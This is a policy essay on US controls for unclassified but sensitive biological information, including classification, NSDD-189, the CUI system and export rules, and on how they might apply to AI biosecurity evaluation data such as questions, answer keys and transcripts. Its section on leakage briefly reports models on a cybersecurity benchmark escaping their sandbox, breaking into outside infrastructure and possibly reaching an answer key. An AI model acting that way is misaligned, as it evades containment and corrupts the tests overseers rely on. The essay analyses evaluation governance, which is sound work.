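# Controls on biological information that is neither classified nor freely published, and whether they suit AI evaluation data

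## What lies between secret and published, and why AI testing raises the question

The United States limits access to some biological information without classifying it. Federal rules restrict who may hold dangerous pathogens, who may learn how to produce or modify them, and which experiments public money may support. These rules fall between classification, which limits access to people with a government clearance, and open publication, which lets anyone read the information. Different agencies created them under different laws over about four decades.

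In the 2020s, AI testing created a new kind of material that falls between secret and published. Companies that build advanced AI systems now test whether those systems could help someone make a biological weapon, and the tests generate questions, answers, conversations and scores. Some of this material is too sensitive to post online, but most of it is not the government's to classify. Whether the existing controls would work for it depends on what they cover and how they have performed.

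### Secret, published, and the rest

*Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets up a uniform system for classifying, safeguarding and declassifying national security information. Federal law counts information as classified only if the government has designated it and clearly marked or represented it as classified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. To read classified information, a person needs a security clearance and a need to know that particular information.

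The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) explains that information becomes classified only when an official acts to classify it, and that officials can do this only for work done in government laboratories or under government contract. The two exceptions are information about nuclear weapons, which may be secret from the start whoever produces it, and patent applications, on which the government may impose secrecy orders. Otherwise, the government cannot classify what a company learns with its own staff and money, however alarming. But if a government laboratory runs an AI test, or pays a contractor to run one, the government could classify the results.

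Publication is the default for university science. Since 1985, federal policy has left fundamental research unrestricted unless the government classifies it or a statute provides otherwise. The information between classified and published includes unpublished company research, government files that agencies withhold under the loose label "sensitive but unclassified", and findings that a scientist could lawfully publish but perhaps should not. Michael Imperiale and David Relman, in a paper for the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), argued that some life-science research belongs in this gray area and might warrant restriction. Others at the same workshops replied that effort would be better spent on working out what is dangerous and building defences against it.

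Much biological information falls between secret and published because secrecy suits biology less well than nuclear physics or cryptography, the two fields a National Academies committee compared it with in 2004. A bomb-maker needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to get, and keeping weapons design secret harms few civilian interests. Cryptographers can work with pencil and paper, but there were few of them. Their leading journal then published about 20 papers a year, and many authors voluntarily sent drafts to the National Security Agency for review. In biology, by contrast, the basic science behind a vaccine is largely the science behind a weapon, and the American Society for Microbiology alone published some 6,000 papers a year. Full secrecy would have covered a vast amount of ordinary medicine, so the government chose narrower controls.

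### Materials, know-how and research

Those narrower controls work in three different ways, and people who propose to "extend biosecurity rules to AI" often don't make clear which one they mean.

The select-agent rules cover physical materials. An institution must register with the government to possess, use or transfer a listed pathogen or toxin, and the people who will have access to it must pass screening. Someone who knows everything about a listed virus but possesses none of it does not have to register.

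Export controls cover know-how. The Commerce Department's rules cover "technology", meaning the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled product, and the State Department's rules cover the military equivalent, "technical data". A conversation can be an export, even inside the United States, if the listener is a foreign national. The National Academies noted in 2017 that the same conversation between two American citizens in the same country is not an export.

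The United States controls some research through conditions on funding. The current conditions date from July 20, 2026, when the United States Government (2026) issued its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research. The policy bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by outcomes such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible. Borderline proposals go to an independent review body with a plan for reducing the risk, which may include cybersecurity, limits on technology transfer and notice to journals before a manuscript is submitted. Because the policy works through funding, it has less force over institutions that take no federal funds, which are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. In a footnote, the government acknowledges that stopping such work by all American entities would take further statutory action.

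The select-agent rules don't apply to an ordinary AI test, because nobody handles a pathogen when a model answers questions on a screen. The funding policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless a country, institution or individual of concern is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify, in the laboratory, an agent that meets its definitions, even if the design came from a computer. Most AI tests involve no laboratory work, but a study in which volunteers do bench work with an AI assistant could fall under either set of rules, depending on the organisms and the funding.

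That leaves export control, which applies to information wherever it is held. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that prompts, model outputs and evaluation reports may all contain controlled know-how. The rules exempt published information, but a firm's confidential test results would generally not qualify. Two export lawyers told the National Academies committee that, under the Commerce Department's rules, a researcher can lift the controls from unrestricted, unclassified results by releasing them to the public, whatever they contain. A developer that keeps a worrying transcript private as a precaution may therefore face a legal burden that a less careful developer would avoid by publishing it. The State Department's rules are stricter about online posting. This is a legal reading by three lawyers, and Bloomfield and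 colleagues ask the agencies for guidance on it, but it explains why AI testing falls in the middle tier without anyone having decided to put it there.

### What an AI test leaves behind

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of advanced AI developers, distinguishes three main ways of testing a model's biological capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually graded automatically, that evaluators can reuse across models. In a red-team exercise, experts interact with a model to try to elicit harmful material, often despite its safeguards. A controlled study compares people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

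"AI evaluation data" means the records that these exercises produce. The parts are worth separating, because a rule that suits one of them may be absurd for another:

- Questions: the items or tasks set to the model. Some concern hazardous knowledge directly. Others are proxy questions, about knowledge close to the hazard, which an evaluator writes so that the test itself gives nothing dangerous away.
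- Answer keys: the responses that the evaluator counts as correct.
- Prompts: the full text given to the model, including instructions and, in red-teaming, whatever wording got past a safeguard.
- Transcripts: what the model wrote and did in reply, including any searches it ran and tools it used.
- Scoring notes: the grading criteria, the graders' decisions and the rules for counting an answer as right, wrong or missing.
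- Aggregate scores: the totals and averages that reach a public report.

A score can depend on its scoring notes, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows. On several of its knowledge benchmarks, the instructions showed the expected answer format with a dollar sign as a placeholder. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the software then treated clear answers as missing. A reader who saw only the final percentage would have mistaken this formatting fault for ignorance of biology.

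*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for what reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models should disclose, drawn up after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Under these criteria, a report should give the number of items, explain how the evaluators made and checked the grading criteria, and show at least one question with a sample answer. Sensitive parts of the sample may be redacted, as long as readers can still judge how hard the task was. Some evaluators already work roughly this way. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), for instance, includes two paired examples, while the full set of 107 evaluations is held under restricted access.

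### Two reasons to withhold it

One reason is hazard, since a reader can learn about a weapon from a detailed question and learn more from a correct answer. McCaslin and colleagues' examples of hazardous content include detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, completing critical steps of an attack, and particular pathogens where the details are not widely known. Transcripts deserve special care because a model trained only on public sources may combine them into something that no single source contains. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting tiers adds "attention hazards", which draw notice to a route for misuse that people might otherwise have overlooked. Even a result alone can therefore be sensitive if it identifies a model that is both capable and poorly guarded.

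People invoke the hazard with more confidence than the evidence supports. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance rests on expert discussion among its member firms and cites no case in which a published test item helped an attacker. The lack of such a case is a stronger argument against withholding methods and totals than against caution about an answer key for a weapons question, where one case would be too many. The guidance also mentions proprietary interest as a reason for keeping some datasets private, but commercial secrecy should not be presented as a biosecurity measure.

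The other reason is contamination, which applies to harmless questions as much as to dangerous ones. Developers train models on enormous collections of text from the internet. If a test and its answers are in the collection, the model may score well because it was trained on them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that this can make a model appear more capable than it is, which in a safety test means a false alarm, with the model seeming to cross a threshold it has not reached. Rewording the test items does not help much. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which a fairly small model, trained on rephrased test items, reached the scores of the much larger GPT-4.

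Withholding a test blocks only one of the five routes that Angulo and colleagues identify by which a model can reach a score without the ability the score is supposed to measure. That route is training on the item itself. The model may also have trained on the source from which someone wrote the item, on later news that gave away the answer, or on so many questions of the same pattern that it needs no reasoning. Or it may find the answer during the test by searching the web or its own working environment. A secret question written from a published virology paper is exposed from the day it is written, since the paper is already in the training data. The classification is based more on reasoning than on measurement, and two outside coders who applied it to 41 documents agreed rather poorly. Still, the point about published sources seems hard to dispute in a field as open as biology.

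Hazard and contamination also require keeping out different people. The main concern with hazardous information is a stranger with bad intentions, and the model's developer is a natural party to trust. The Frontier Model Forum would share private datasets with developers when the data are relevant to a decision they face. To prevent contamination, however, the questions must stay out of the developer's training pipeline. An access list drawn up for one purpose could therefore let in the wrong party for the other. The two concerns also last for different lengths of time. Owners can publish a harmless test without loss once they have retired it, while a dangerous protocol may stay dangerous for decades.

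Neither reason justifies withholding everything, because someone has to check the work. Often only the transcript shows whether a model derived an answer or looked it up. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer who leaves sensitive details out of a public report should give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report. This is a small-scale form of controlled access, and it immediately raises practical problems long familiar from older controls.

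### Five questions for any control

In 2016 Philip Campbell of the journal *Nature* told the National Academies committee why his journal would not send redacted findings to a chosen few. He asked who would hold the data, who would decide on access and by what criteria, and how a university could keep the material confidential once it had arrived. Campbell raised these questions as objections to a scheme he thought infeasible in practice. Together with questions about foreign participation and cost, they make five questions that can be used to assess every control in the middle tier, old or proposed.

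1. What does it cover, and who decides? A vague category deters lawful work and leaves nobody sure what to protect. In an early review of "sensitive but unclassified" controls, the Congressional Research Service listed uniform concepts, standard penalties and an appeals process among the matters for Congress to consider. For AI tests the decision could fall to the developer, an outside evaluator or an agency, and their interests differ.

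2. Who gets in, and how fast? Export authorization can take a month or more, by the estimate of Bloomfield and colleagues, while competition pushes AI companies to finish their evaluations within weeks. Vetting that would be tolerable for a three-year laboratory project may arrive after the model is on sale.

3. Can foreign and outside experts take part? Many leading biosecurity specialists are Canadian, British or European, and developers rely on outside firms and on partners such as Britain's AI institute. A rule that admits only American employees of the developer would be simple to run. It would also exclude many of the people best able to find fault with the test.

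4. What protects the information from leaks and from disclosure requests? Data that a company hands to a federal agency may become a government record, open to request under the Freedom of Information Act unless an exemption applies. Congress wrote such an exemption for information about who possesses select agents. AI tests add a peculiar source of leakage, the system under test. In July 2026, as Angulo and colleagues recount, models on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and broke into outside infrastructure. The operator and independent investigators disagree about whether that breach reached an answer key, and the investigators found altered transcripts.

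5. What does it cost legitimate work? After the select-agent rules came in, some laboratories destroyed archived samples and cut back on exchanges with colleagues. The National Academies committee of 2004 went further and concluded that mandatory information controls on life-science research would be difficult and expensive, with little likely gain in security. Part of that verdict rested on the size of the field, with its thousands of journals and scattered laboratories. AI evaluators are a small community, closer in number to the cryptographers of a generation ago, so that part carries less weight here. The committee's other worry, that restricted findings escape the scrutiny by which scientists catch mistakes, applies to a secret benchmark in full.

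## 1982 to 2016: the rule that research is classified or open, and the labels that grew beside it

Current American policy on unclassified research grew out of a dispute over Soviet access to it. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration feared that Soviet visitors and readers were taking militarily useful technology from American universities, and it tried to restrict scientific communication in several fields. One Defense Department proposal would have let the department review manuscripts in sensitive areas before researchers published them. The department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (National Academies, 1982), is usually called the Corson report.

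The panel agreed that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, much of it with direct military uses. But it found that universities and open publication accounted for very little of the loss. It worried more about the know-how a visitor picks up by working on a project for a long time than about papers. It also doubted that controls would work for long, because the Soviets had many other channels, some beyond American jurisdiction, and universities had no practical way to track who learned what. It preferred "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead, to security by secrecy.

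### Corson's gray area

The panel sorted university research into a very large open area, a small area that the government should classify, and a narrow gray area between them. It recommended no restriction of any kind on university research unless the work involved a technology that met all four of these criteria:

- The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science turns into applications quickly.
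- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could also supply it has equally secure controls.

The panel's example was work on large-scale integrated circuits, where campus research could merge directly into manufacturing methods with military uses. Even there, it wanted only mild limits, set out in a written agreement. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from taking part in a project it paid for, but not from the building or from classes. It could also ask to see certain manuscripts when the publisher did, and would have 60 days to request changes. The university would keep the right to publish even if the agency objected. The panel wanted the government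 to keep a running count of such restrictions, and it advised against using export rules for gray-area work.

Most biology would fail the fourth criterion because, as a National Academies committee pointed out in 2004, biotechnology is an international activity and knowledge relevant to weapons is widely held. The third criterion would also need rewriting, since it measures the benefit to a rival army and the main concerns in biology today include small groups. An unpublished transcript from a company's AI test fits the fourth criterion better than most biology does, because the developer may be the only source, at least until a competitor's model produces the same answer.

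### Directive 189

Three years later, President Reagan issued the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189 or NSDD-189. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, whose results ordinarily stay restricted for commercial or security reasons.

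The policy is that the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Classification is the mechanism for controlling federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories when national security requires it. The funding agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards the money, and must review its awards periodically. Nobody may restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified research of this kind, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

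The directive cites the Corson panel's findings but leaves out its gray area. According to a note in the 2017 National Academies volume, the kind of restrictions the panel had in mind would therefore require either a revised directive or a specific statute.

Scientists welcomed the directive. An editorial in *Physics Today*, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, called it a milestone in a dispute that had run since a Defense Science Board report of 1976. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a warier article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the relief on campuses but pointed to a loophole in the directive and in the memorandum that accompanied it to Cabinet officers. The exception for statutes is indeed wide. Export-control statutes already covered technical data in 1985, although export law has its own exclusion for fundamental research,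 and Congress can pass further restrictions at any time. A president can also replace the directive, but none has withdrawn it. The Bush administration reaffirmed it in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, pending a review of export policy.

For AI testing, the directive's protection depends on who does the work and who pays for it. If a university group builds a biology benchmark with a federal grant, its funder cannot order it to keep the questions private without classifying them or citing a statute. A company that tests its own model with its own money has no such protection, because its work is proprietary and involves no federal award.

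### Fifty-six labels

NSDD-189 dealt with research results, but agencies went on restricting unclassified government files under labels of their own. The CIA's *I Wholehearted Support Your Proposal for an NSC-Led Effort* (March 1985), a letter written six months before the directive and now in the agency's public archive, backed a plan to deny the Soviet Union "sensitive" scientific and technical information available through the National Technical Information Service, which distributes government reports. In 1986 the White House tried to define "sensitive but unclassified" for the whole government. The definition was so broad that the White House had to withdraw the policy the next year after protests, though the label survived.

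The National Academies committee of 2004 reproduced an Energy Department definition broad enough to cover anything whose disclosure, misuse, alteration or destruction could harm national security or "government interests", which ranged from finance to agriculture. After a spying scandal at the department's laboratories in 1999, Congress set civil penalties for disclosing "sensitive" information. The department never wrote the implementing rules, and in January 2000 its general counsel concluded that, without a definition, it could not enforce the restrictions on anyone.

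A 1999 Energy Department list of subjects that staff and contractors should be careful about discussing with non-citizens included genome sequences and databases, genetic engineering techniques, and vaccines. The list was particularly relevant to biologists because the department's own laboratories were doing important work on the human genome at the time.

The label spread after 2001. The Bush administration urged agencies to use every applicable exemption when members of the public asked for sensitive but unclassified records. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 directed the president to identify and safeguard sensitive but unclassified homeland security information, but did not define "sensitive". Early in 2002 the Defense Department drafted a requirement that researchers get its approval before discussing or publishing any unclassified work it had funded, which is hard to reconcile with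 NSDD-189. The department withdrew the draft after heavy criticism from scientists.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, counted the labels in *Information Sharing* (2006). The 26 agencies it surveyed reported 56 different labels, 16 of them from the Energy Department. Thirteen agencies used "For Official Use Only", with at least five definitions among them. The Department of Health and Human Services had a label called "Select Agent Sensitive Information". The count was somewhat arbitrary because each agency decided for itself what counted as a label (only one reported "draft"), but the findings about how agencies ran these systems are harder to dismiss. Of the 20 agencies that said who could apply their labels, 13 let any employee apply at least one. At NASA, that meant about 20,000 civil servants and 80,000 contract employees. Eighteen of 23 agencies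 had no procedure for checking that staff used the labels properly, and only two agencies set time limits.

The labels didn't protect the information very well either. The Department of Homeland Security told GAO that state and local partners had sometimes posted its restricted material on public websites. Eleven agencies doubted that others could protect what they shared, which could lead them to share less. A local police force might receive the same facts about a smuggling ring from two federal agencies, under two labels with different storage rules.

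### How controlled unclassified information works

President George W. Bush introduced the name "controlled unclassified information", or CUI, in 2008 for terrorism-related material. In 2010, President Obama signed Executive Order 13556, which made CUI a single system for the whole executive branch. The order also put the National Archives in charge, as Cozen O'Connor's *Start Spreading the News* recounts. The Archives issued the detailed rule in 2016.

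An official can label a document CUI only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect that type of information. Alarming contents are not enough on their own. The Archives lists each approved category, with its legal authority, in a public registry. Under the 2010 order, an official who has significant doubt about whether the label applies must leave it off. Most categories follow one set of handling rules, known as CUI Basic. If the underlying law sets its own handling rules, the category is CUI Specified and those rules take precedence.

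Whoever designates a document as CUI puts "CUI" or "Controlled" at the top and identifies the responsible agency. For CUI Specified, the marking must also give the category. The holder must protect the information even if the marking is missing, which still causes trouble for contractors.

The safeguards for CUI are modest compared with those for classified information. A person holding paper CUI must keep it under direct control or behind at least one physical barrier, such as a locked drawer. Federal computer systems that hold CUI must meet a "moderate" standard of confidentiality, and contractors' systems generally follow security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

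A person needs a lawful government purpose to see CUI. This requirement is much easier to meet than those for a security clearance, and it involves no background investigation. The agency that designated the information may add limits, such as restricting it to federal employees, excluding foreign nationals or naming the permitted readers. Foreign partners can also qualify unless the agency or the underlying law excludes them, which is an advantage for a biological test that needs British or Canadian reviewers.

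Agencies should lift the controls as soon as the underlying authority no longer requires them. The controls have no general expiry date, but an agency may choose in advance a date or event that will end them. This would suit a test withheld only to prevent contamination, but not a hazardous answer key. Lifting the controls does not by itself authorize publication. Someone who holds the information and thinks the designation is wrong can challenge it.

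### Contractors, and a company's own data

CUI covers information that the government creates or possesses. Crowell & Moring's *Last Call* (2026) summarises the definition as also covering information that other entities create or possess, but the 2016 rule includes this information only if they create or possess it for the government. Information in a private organisation's own systems is not CUI if the organisation neither received it from an agency nor produced it for one. The rule binds federal agencies directly, but binds a contractor or university only through a contract, grant or other agreement.

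A test that an AI company designs, pays for and runs on its own model falls outside the CUI system, however dangerous the transcript is. If an agency hires the company to write the test, the questions could be CUI, provided some authority covers them. If the company gives an agency a copy of its private results, the agency may have to treat its copy as CUI, but the company can still do as it likes with the original.

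Sixteen years after the executive order, the government has not finished the rule that would put standard CUI terms into contracts across all agencies. The Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA first proposed one on January 15, 2025, in the Federal Register (2025). A regulatory agenda published in the Federal Register that September listed the rule at its final stage, but on June 23, 2026, the council that writes federal procurement rules proposed a revised version as part of a general rewrite of procurement law. According to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026), the revised version would extend to civilian agencies' contractors the protection and incident-reporting duties that have traditionally fallen on defence contractors. The comment period closed on July 23. Meanwhile, the Pentagon paused its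 programme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity.

The council moved on to other parts of the rewrite and by September 18 had started eight of twelve planned rulemakings, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The latest batch gave no date for final rules. In early October 2026 the CUI rule still appeared to be a proposal. Until the rule is final, a civilian agency that commissions a biological AI test has to write its own terms for protecting the data.

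*Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved* (Kyzer, 2026) describes contractors who still struggle to establish what information they must protect and who must identify it. In its comments on the proposal, EDUCAUSE, the association for information technology in higher education, asked the council for objective signs that would let a contractor recognise CUI that an agency had mismarked or failed to mark. Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment* notes that the council also invited comment on when a contractor's proprietary information counts as CUI. That may be the most important point in the rule for an AI developer under federal contract, since its test data could be both its own property and part of what the government paid for.

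### What the label does in a records request

Under the 2010 order, a CUI marking has no bearing on whether a document is released under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). To withhold a marked document, the agency must find one of the Act's own exemptions. Before CUI, GAO found four agencies using those exemptions as their basic test for which documents to label, though they used three different labels. The Defense Department wrote "For Official Use Only", the State Department and the foreign aid agency wrote "Sensitive But Unclassified", and the Environmental Protection Agency wrote "FOIA".

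The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't cover all hazardous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not use an exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold data about explosives stored at a base in Washington State. Agencies had relied on that exemption for years to protect material that might help someone cause harm. If a company gives an agency test results in confidence, the agency may be able to withhold them under a separate exemption for confidential commercial information. Test questions written by the government's own scientists are harder to fit under an exemption. Unless the questions are classified, the agency would need some other exemption or a statute that specifically authorizes withholding, such as the one that protects the registration details of laboratories holding select agents.

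### The nuclear exception, and the gap in biology

Congress has passed statutes of this kind for nuclear information, and they go well beyond FOIA. In 1981 it gave the Energy Department authority over "unclassified controlled nuclear information". The National Academies committee of 2004 describes this category as covering the design of certain nuclear facilities, the security measures that protect them and their material, and some weapons information that the government has declassified. The information is exempt from release under FOIA, and anyone who disseminates it without authorization faces civil penalties. The department may restrict information only if its release could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by making bomb production, theft or sabotage significantly more likely. GAO found this label among the better run because only specially trained reviewers could apply or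 remove it.

A related category, Safeguards Information, covers security arrangements at civilian nuclear sites. It covers more privately held information than ordinary CUI does, since it can include a power company's own security plan, and its penalties also apply to people without a nuclear licence. Both categories are listed in the CUI registry, but their legal force comes from the Atomic Energy Act.

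Biological know-how has no obvious counterpart. The nearest category in the registry is probably export-controlled information, which would include government-held technology for producing or handling listed pathogens, but only to the extent that export law controls it. The exemption for select-agent registrations covers laboratories and their stocks, and has little to do with how a pathogen works. An agency that wanted to mark a dangerous biological answer key as CUI might therefore find no authority that fits, unless the content was export-controlled or a contractor's trade secret. When the 56 labels were in use, Health and Human Services could invent "Select Agent Sensitive Information". Under CUI it would have to cite a law, regulation or government-wide policy. That requirement is an improvement overall, but it might leave an official who holds such an answer key with no label to use.

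Congress could close this gap with a biological version of the nuclear statute, but it would be much harder to draft. A reactor's security plan describes one site and has few legitimate readers, while a fact about virulence may matter to every laboratory working on a vaccine. A narrow statute on test questions and answer keys would avoid some of that difficulty, because far fewer people need them.

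### Whether to reopen the 1985 rule

Michael Imperiale and David Relman argued in 2017 that some life-science research belongs in Corson's gray area, partly because circumstances had changed since 1985. Imperiale told the National Academies committee that the United States had a large technological lead over its adversaries then but no longer does. He and Relman wanted a system that would give risky findings promptly to people who could use them well, delay everyone else's access while scientists worked on reducing the danger, and then release the information to all. The system would cover both publicly and privately funded research.

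They also answered the usual objections. They cited the Rajneeshee cult's 1984 salmonella attack in Oregon and the 2001 anthrax letters against the claim that terrorists have no interest in biology. They conceded that nobody can control information fully, but thought it was still worthwhile to slow a malicious reader. They gave little weight to the fact that nobody had yet misused the published papers, since no attacker had flown an airliner into a large building before 2001 either. That comparison shows only that a clean record cannot rule out a disaster. It gives no reason to think a disaster is likely, and the same reasoning would justify restricting almost anything.

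They thought some features of CUI were useful but found it inadequate because it was unclear who would authorize the controls on a piece of research and who would then manage them. The 2016 rule specifies who does this for information that belongs to the government, but not for findings that belong to a university or a company.

Defenders of the 1985 rule, NSDD-189, can point out that it lets researchers learn before the work starts whether it is classified and under which rules, which they often could not do under the alternative the country tried, the "sensitive" label of 2002. The National Academies committee of 2004 feared that such vagueness, combined with heavy penalties, would drive good scientists out of infectious-disease research, where the country most needed them for its defences. Many major universities also refuse classified work on campus, so broader secrecy would deprive the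 government of the graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who do much of the research. Other participants in the meetings held for the National Academies volume of 2017 used Imperiale's point about the lost lead to argue against him, saying that American restraint achieves less if other countries now fund and publish the same kind of work. Some have also argued that later technical information about two disputed papers suggested the findings were less useful for misuse than they had first seemed, and that this would not have emerged if only a few people had been able to read them.

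For university biology, the defenders seem to have the stronger case, mainly because nobody has defined the gray area in a way that a working scientist could apply. AI test data are easier to define because they are a known set of files made for a known purpose. Most of the people who handle them work for one employer or under contract to it. In that respect an AI developer resembles Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory where sensitive results are routine. Duane Lindner and Winalee Carter of Sandia told the National Academies committee that written procedures were not enough there. The laboratory also trains its staff to recognise sensitive information, briefs them on attempts to obtain it, and puts up signs throughout its work areas to remind them that it is present.

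## 1985 to 2026: export controls on biological equipment and know-how

A company's own unpublished findings fall outside the CUI system, but export law can still apply to them. American export rules for biology largely follow lists drawn up jointly by a group of governments that originally focused on chemical weapons.

### From chemicals to pathogens

In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, and that it had bought at least some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Several countries responded by controlling exports of certain chemicals, but their rules differed and buyers soon tried to get around them. Australia proposed a meeting to align the rules, and in June 1985 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels as what became the Australia Group. According to its own history, the group added specific biological agents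 to its lists in the early 1990s, after evidence that dual-use materials were going to biological weapons programmes. It now has 42 member countries plus the European Union, but China and Russia are not members.

The Australia Group is not based on a treaty. Its members adopted guidelines in June 2002 that are formal but not legally binding, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*, and each country enforces the group's lists through its own law. Before approving a sale that another member has refused, a member must consult that member. Members also undertake to stop exports of unlisted goods that a buyer could use in a weapons programme.

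In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security turns the group's decisions into binding rules, which can be slow. The group agreed in 2023 to control neosaxitoxin, a potent nerve toxin, and the American rule took effect in December 2024. The bureau also influences the group. In 2022 and 2023 it asked the public about controlling automated peptide synthesizers, partly to inform the group's discussions, and the group agreed to control them in 2024.

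### How an item gets a control number

An exporter first checks whether the item is on the State Department's list of military items. If it isn't, the exporter checks the Commerce Control List, which includes goods, software and technology, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains. Each entry has a five-character code. In 1C351, the entry for human and animal pathogens and toxins, the 1 stands for the category of materials, chemicals, microorganisms and toxins. The C stands for materials; other entries use B for production equipment, D for software and E for technology. The 3 means that the item is controlled mainly because of chemical and biological weapons.

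These are the main entries for biology, with the countries for which an exporter generally needs a licence:

| Entry | What it covers | Where a licence is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1C351 | Listed human and animal pathogens and toxins | Every country, including Canada |
| 1C353 | Genetic elements and modified organisms linked to listed agents | Every country |
| 1C354 | Listed plant pathogens | Every country |
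| 1E001 | Know-how to develop or produce the agents above | Every country |
| 2B352 | Biological equipment, such as certain separators, isolators and peptide synthesizers | Countries outside the Australia Group |
| 2D352 | Software for certain DNA synthesizers | Countries outside the Australia Group |
| 2E001, 2E002, 2E301 | Know-how to develop, produce or use the equipment | Countries outside the Australia Group |

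The entries refer to one another, so a change to one can extend several. *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (Federal Register, 2023) added four marine toxins to 1C351. Entry 1E001 now covers know-how for making those toxins, even though the bureau did not amend it, because it refers to the items listed in category 1C. When a commenter asked whether genes would also be controlled, the bureau replied that 1C353 already covers any genetic element that codes for a listed toxin.

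An item subject to the Commerce rules but with no entry of its own is called "EAR99". It usually needs no licence unless the destination, buyer or intended use is restricted.

### What "required" means

A general note to the control list limits most know-how entries to technology "required" for a listed item's development, production or use. The regulations define "required" technology as only the portion peculiarly responsible for achieving the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions.

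Development means all stages before serial production, such as design, design research and the testing of prototypes. Production means all the stages of making the item, including quality control. Use means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. The bureau counts information as "use" technology only if it covers all six, unless an entry names fewer. A manual that only explains how to run a machine generally does not qualify.

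These definitions are easier to apply to machines than to microbes. If the list controls a machine above a certain capacity, an engineer can usually identify the drawings that make that capacity possible. But a virus is listed by name, and no performance level separates the controlled version from an uncontrolled one. A general guide to growing cells would seem to fall outside the definition because it applies equally to harmless organisms, while unpublished instructions specific to producing a listed agent would seem to fall inside it. Much of what a microbiologist knows lies between these examples, and the text of the rules gives little help in classifying it.

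The entries for listed pathogens cover know-how for development, production and disposal, but not for use. Information about how a listed pathogen spreads through a population, or how doctors treat the disease it causes, is therefore not controlled technology unless it also shows how to develop or produce the pathogen.

### When an exporter needs a licence, and how long it takes

Once the exporter has the control number, its entry lists the reasons for control, and a chart shows which destinations require a licence for each reason. Husch Blackwell's *BIS Imposes New Export Restrictions On Software For Biological Equipment* (2021) gives an example. Software for certain DNA synthesizers falls under 2D352, whose entry refers to "CB Column 2" of the chart. That column exempts members of the Australia Group, so a sale to Germany needs no licence on that ground, while a sale to China does.

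The chart is stricter for pathogens and the know-how to make them. Exporters need a licence to send these even to Britain or Canada, although an exception lets them send some toxins to close allies, within limits. American law therefore restricts sending an ally unpublished instructions for producing a listed agent more than it restricts sending the equipment. The stricter rule probably makes sense for materials, since a vial can infect people anywhere. For information, it means that exporters need a licence even when the recipients are scientists in an Australia Group country.

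Officials judge applications for biological exports case by case, and refuse them if the export would make a material contribution to chemical or biological weapons. The bureau has nine days to start processing an application and refer it to other departments, usually State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to respond. If they disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees. The process should take no more than 90 days, not counting the time the applicant takes to answer questions.

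Actual processing times vary and appear to have lengthened. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that processing slowed on average between the start of 2025 and mid-2026, and lists staff turnover and a long government shutdown among the causes. It gives no figures, so the size of the delay is unclear.

### Published information and fundamental research

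The Commerce rules do not apply to unclassified technology that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. Information qualifies if it is available in a journal open to any subscriber, in a public library, at an open conference or on a website anyone can visit. The exclusion also covers manuscripts sent to co-authors, editors, reviewers or conference organisers, if the author intends to make the information public once the manuscript is accepted. Separate exclusions cover teaching in catalogue courses and information in patents.

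Fundamental research has its own exclusion, which defines such research much as the 1985 directive does. The exclusion covers technology that arises during, or results from, the research, provided that the researchers intend to publish the technology, are free to do so, and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

A sponsor may review a paper before publication to remove the sponsor's own confidential information, or to protect patent rights if the delay is only temporary. Research would not qualify for the exclusion if the sponsor had a right to block publication of the results. Research at a company, not just at a university, can qualify if the company intends to publish it.

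Confidential results fail both tests, since the public cannot get them and their owner does not intend to publish them. Under a note in the Commerce rules, those rules apply to technology in research results once a researcher, institution or company decides, for any reason, to keep it restricted or proprietary. Even then, the owner needs a licence only if the content falls under a control entry and the rules require a licence for the recipient's country.

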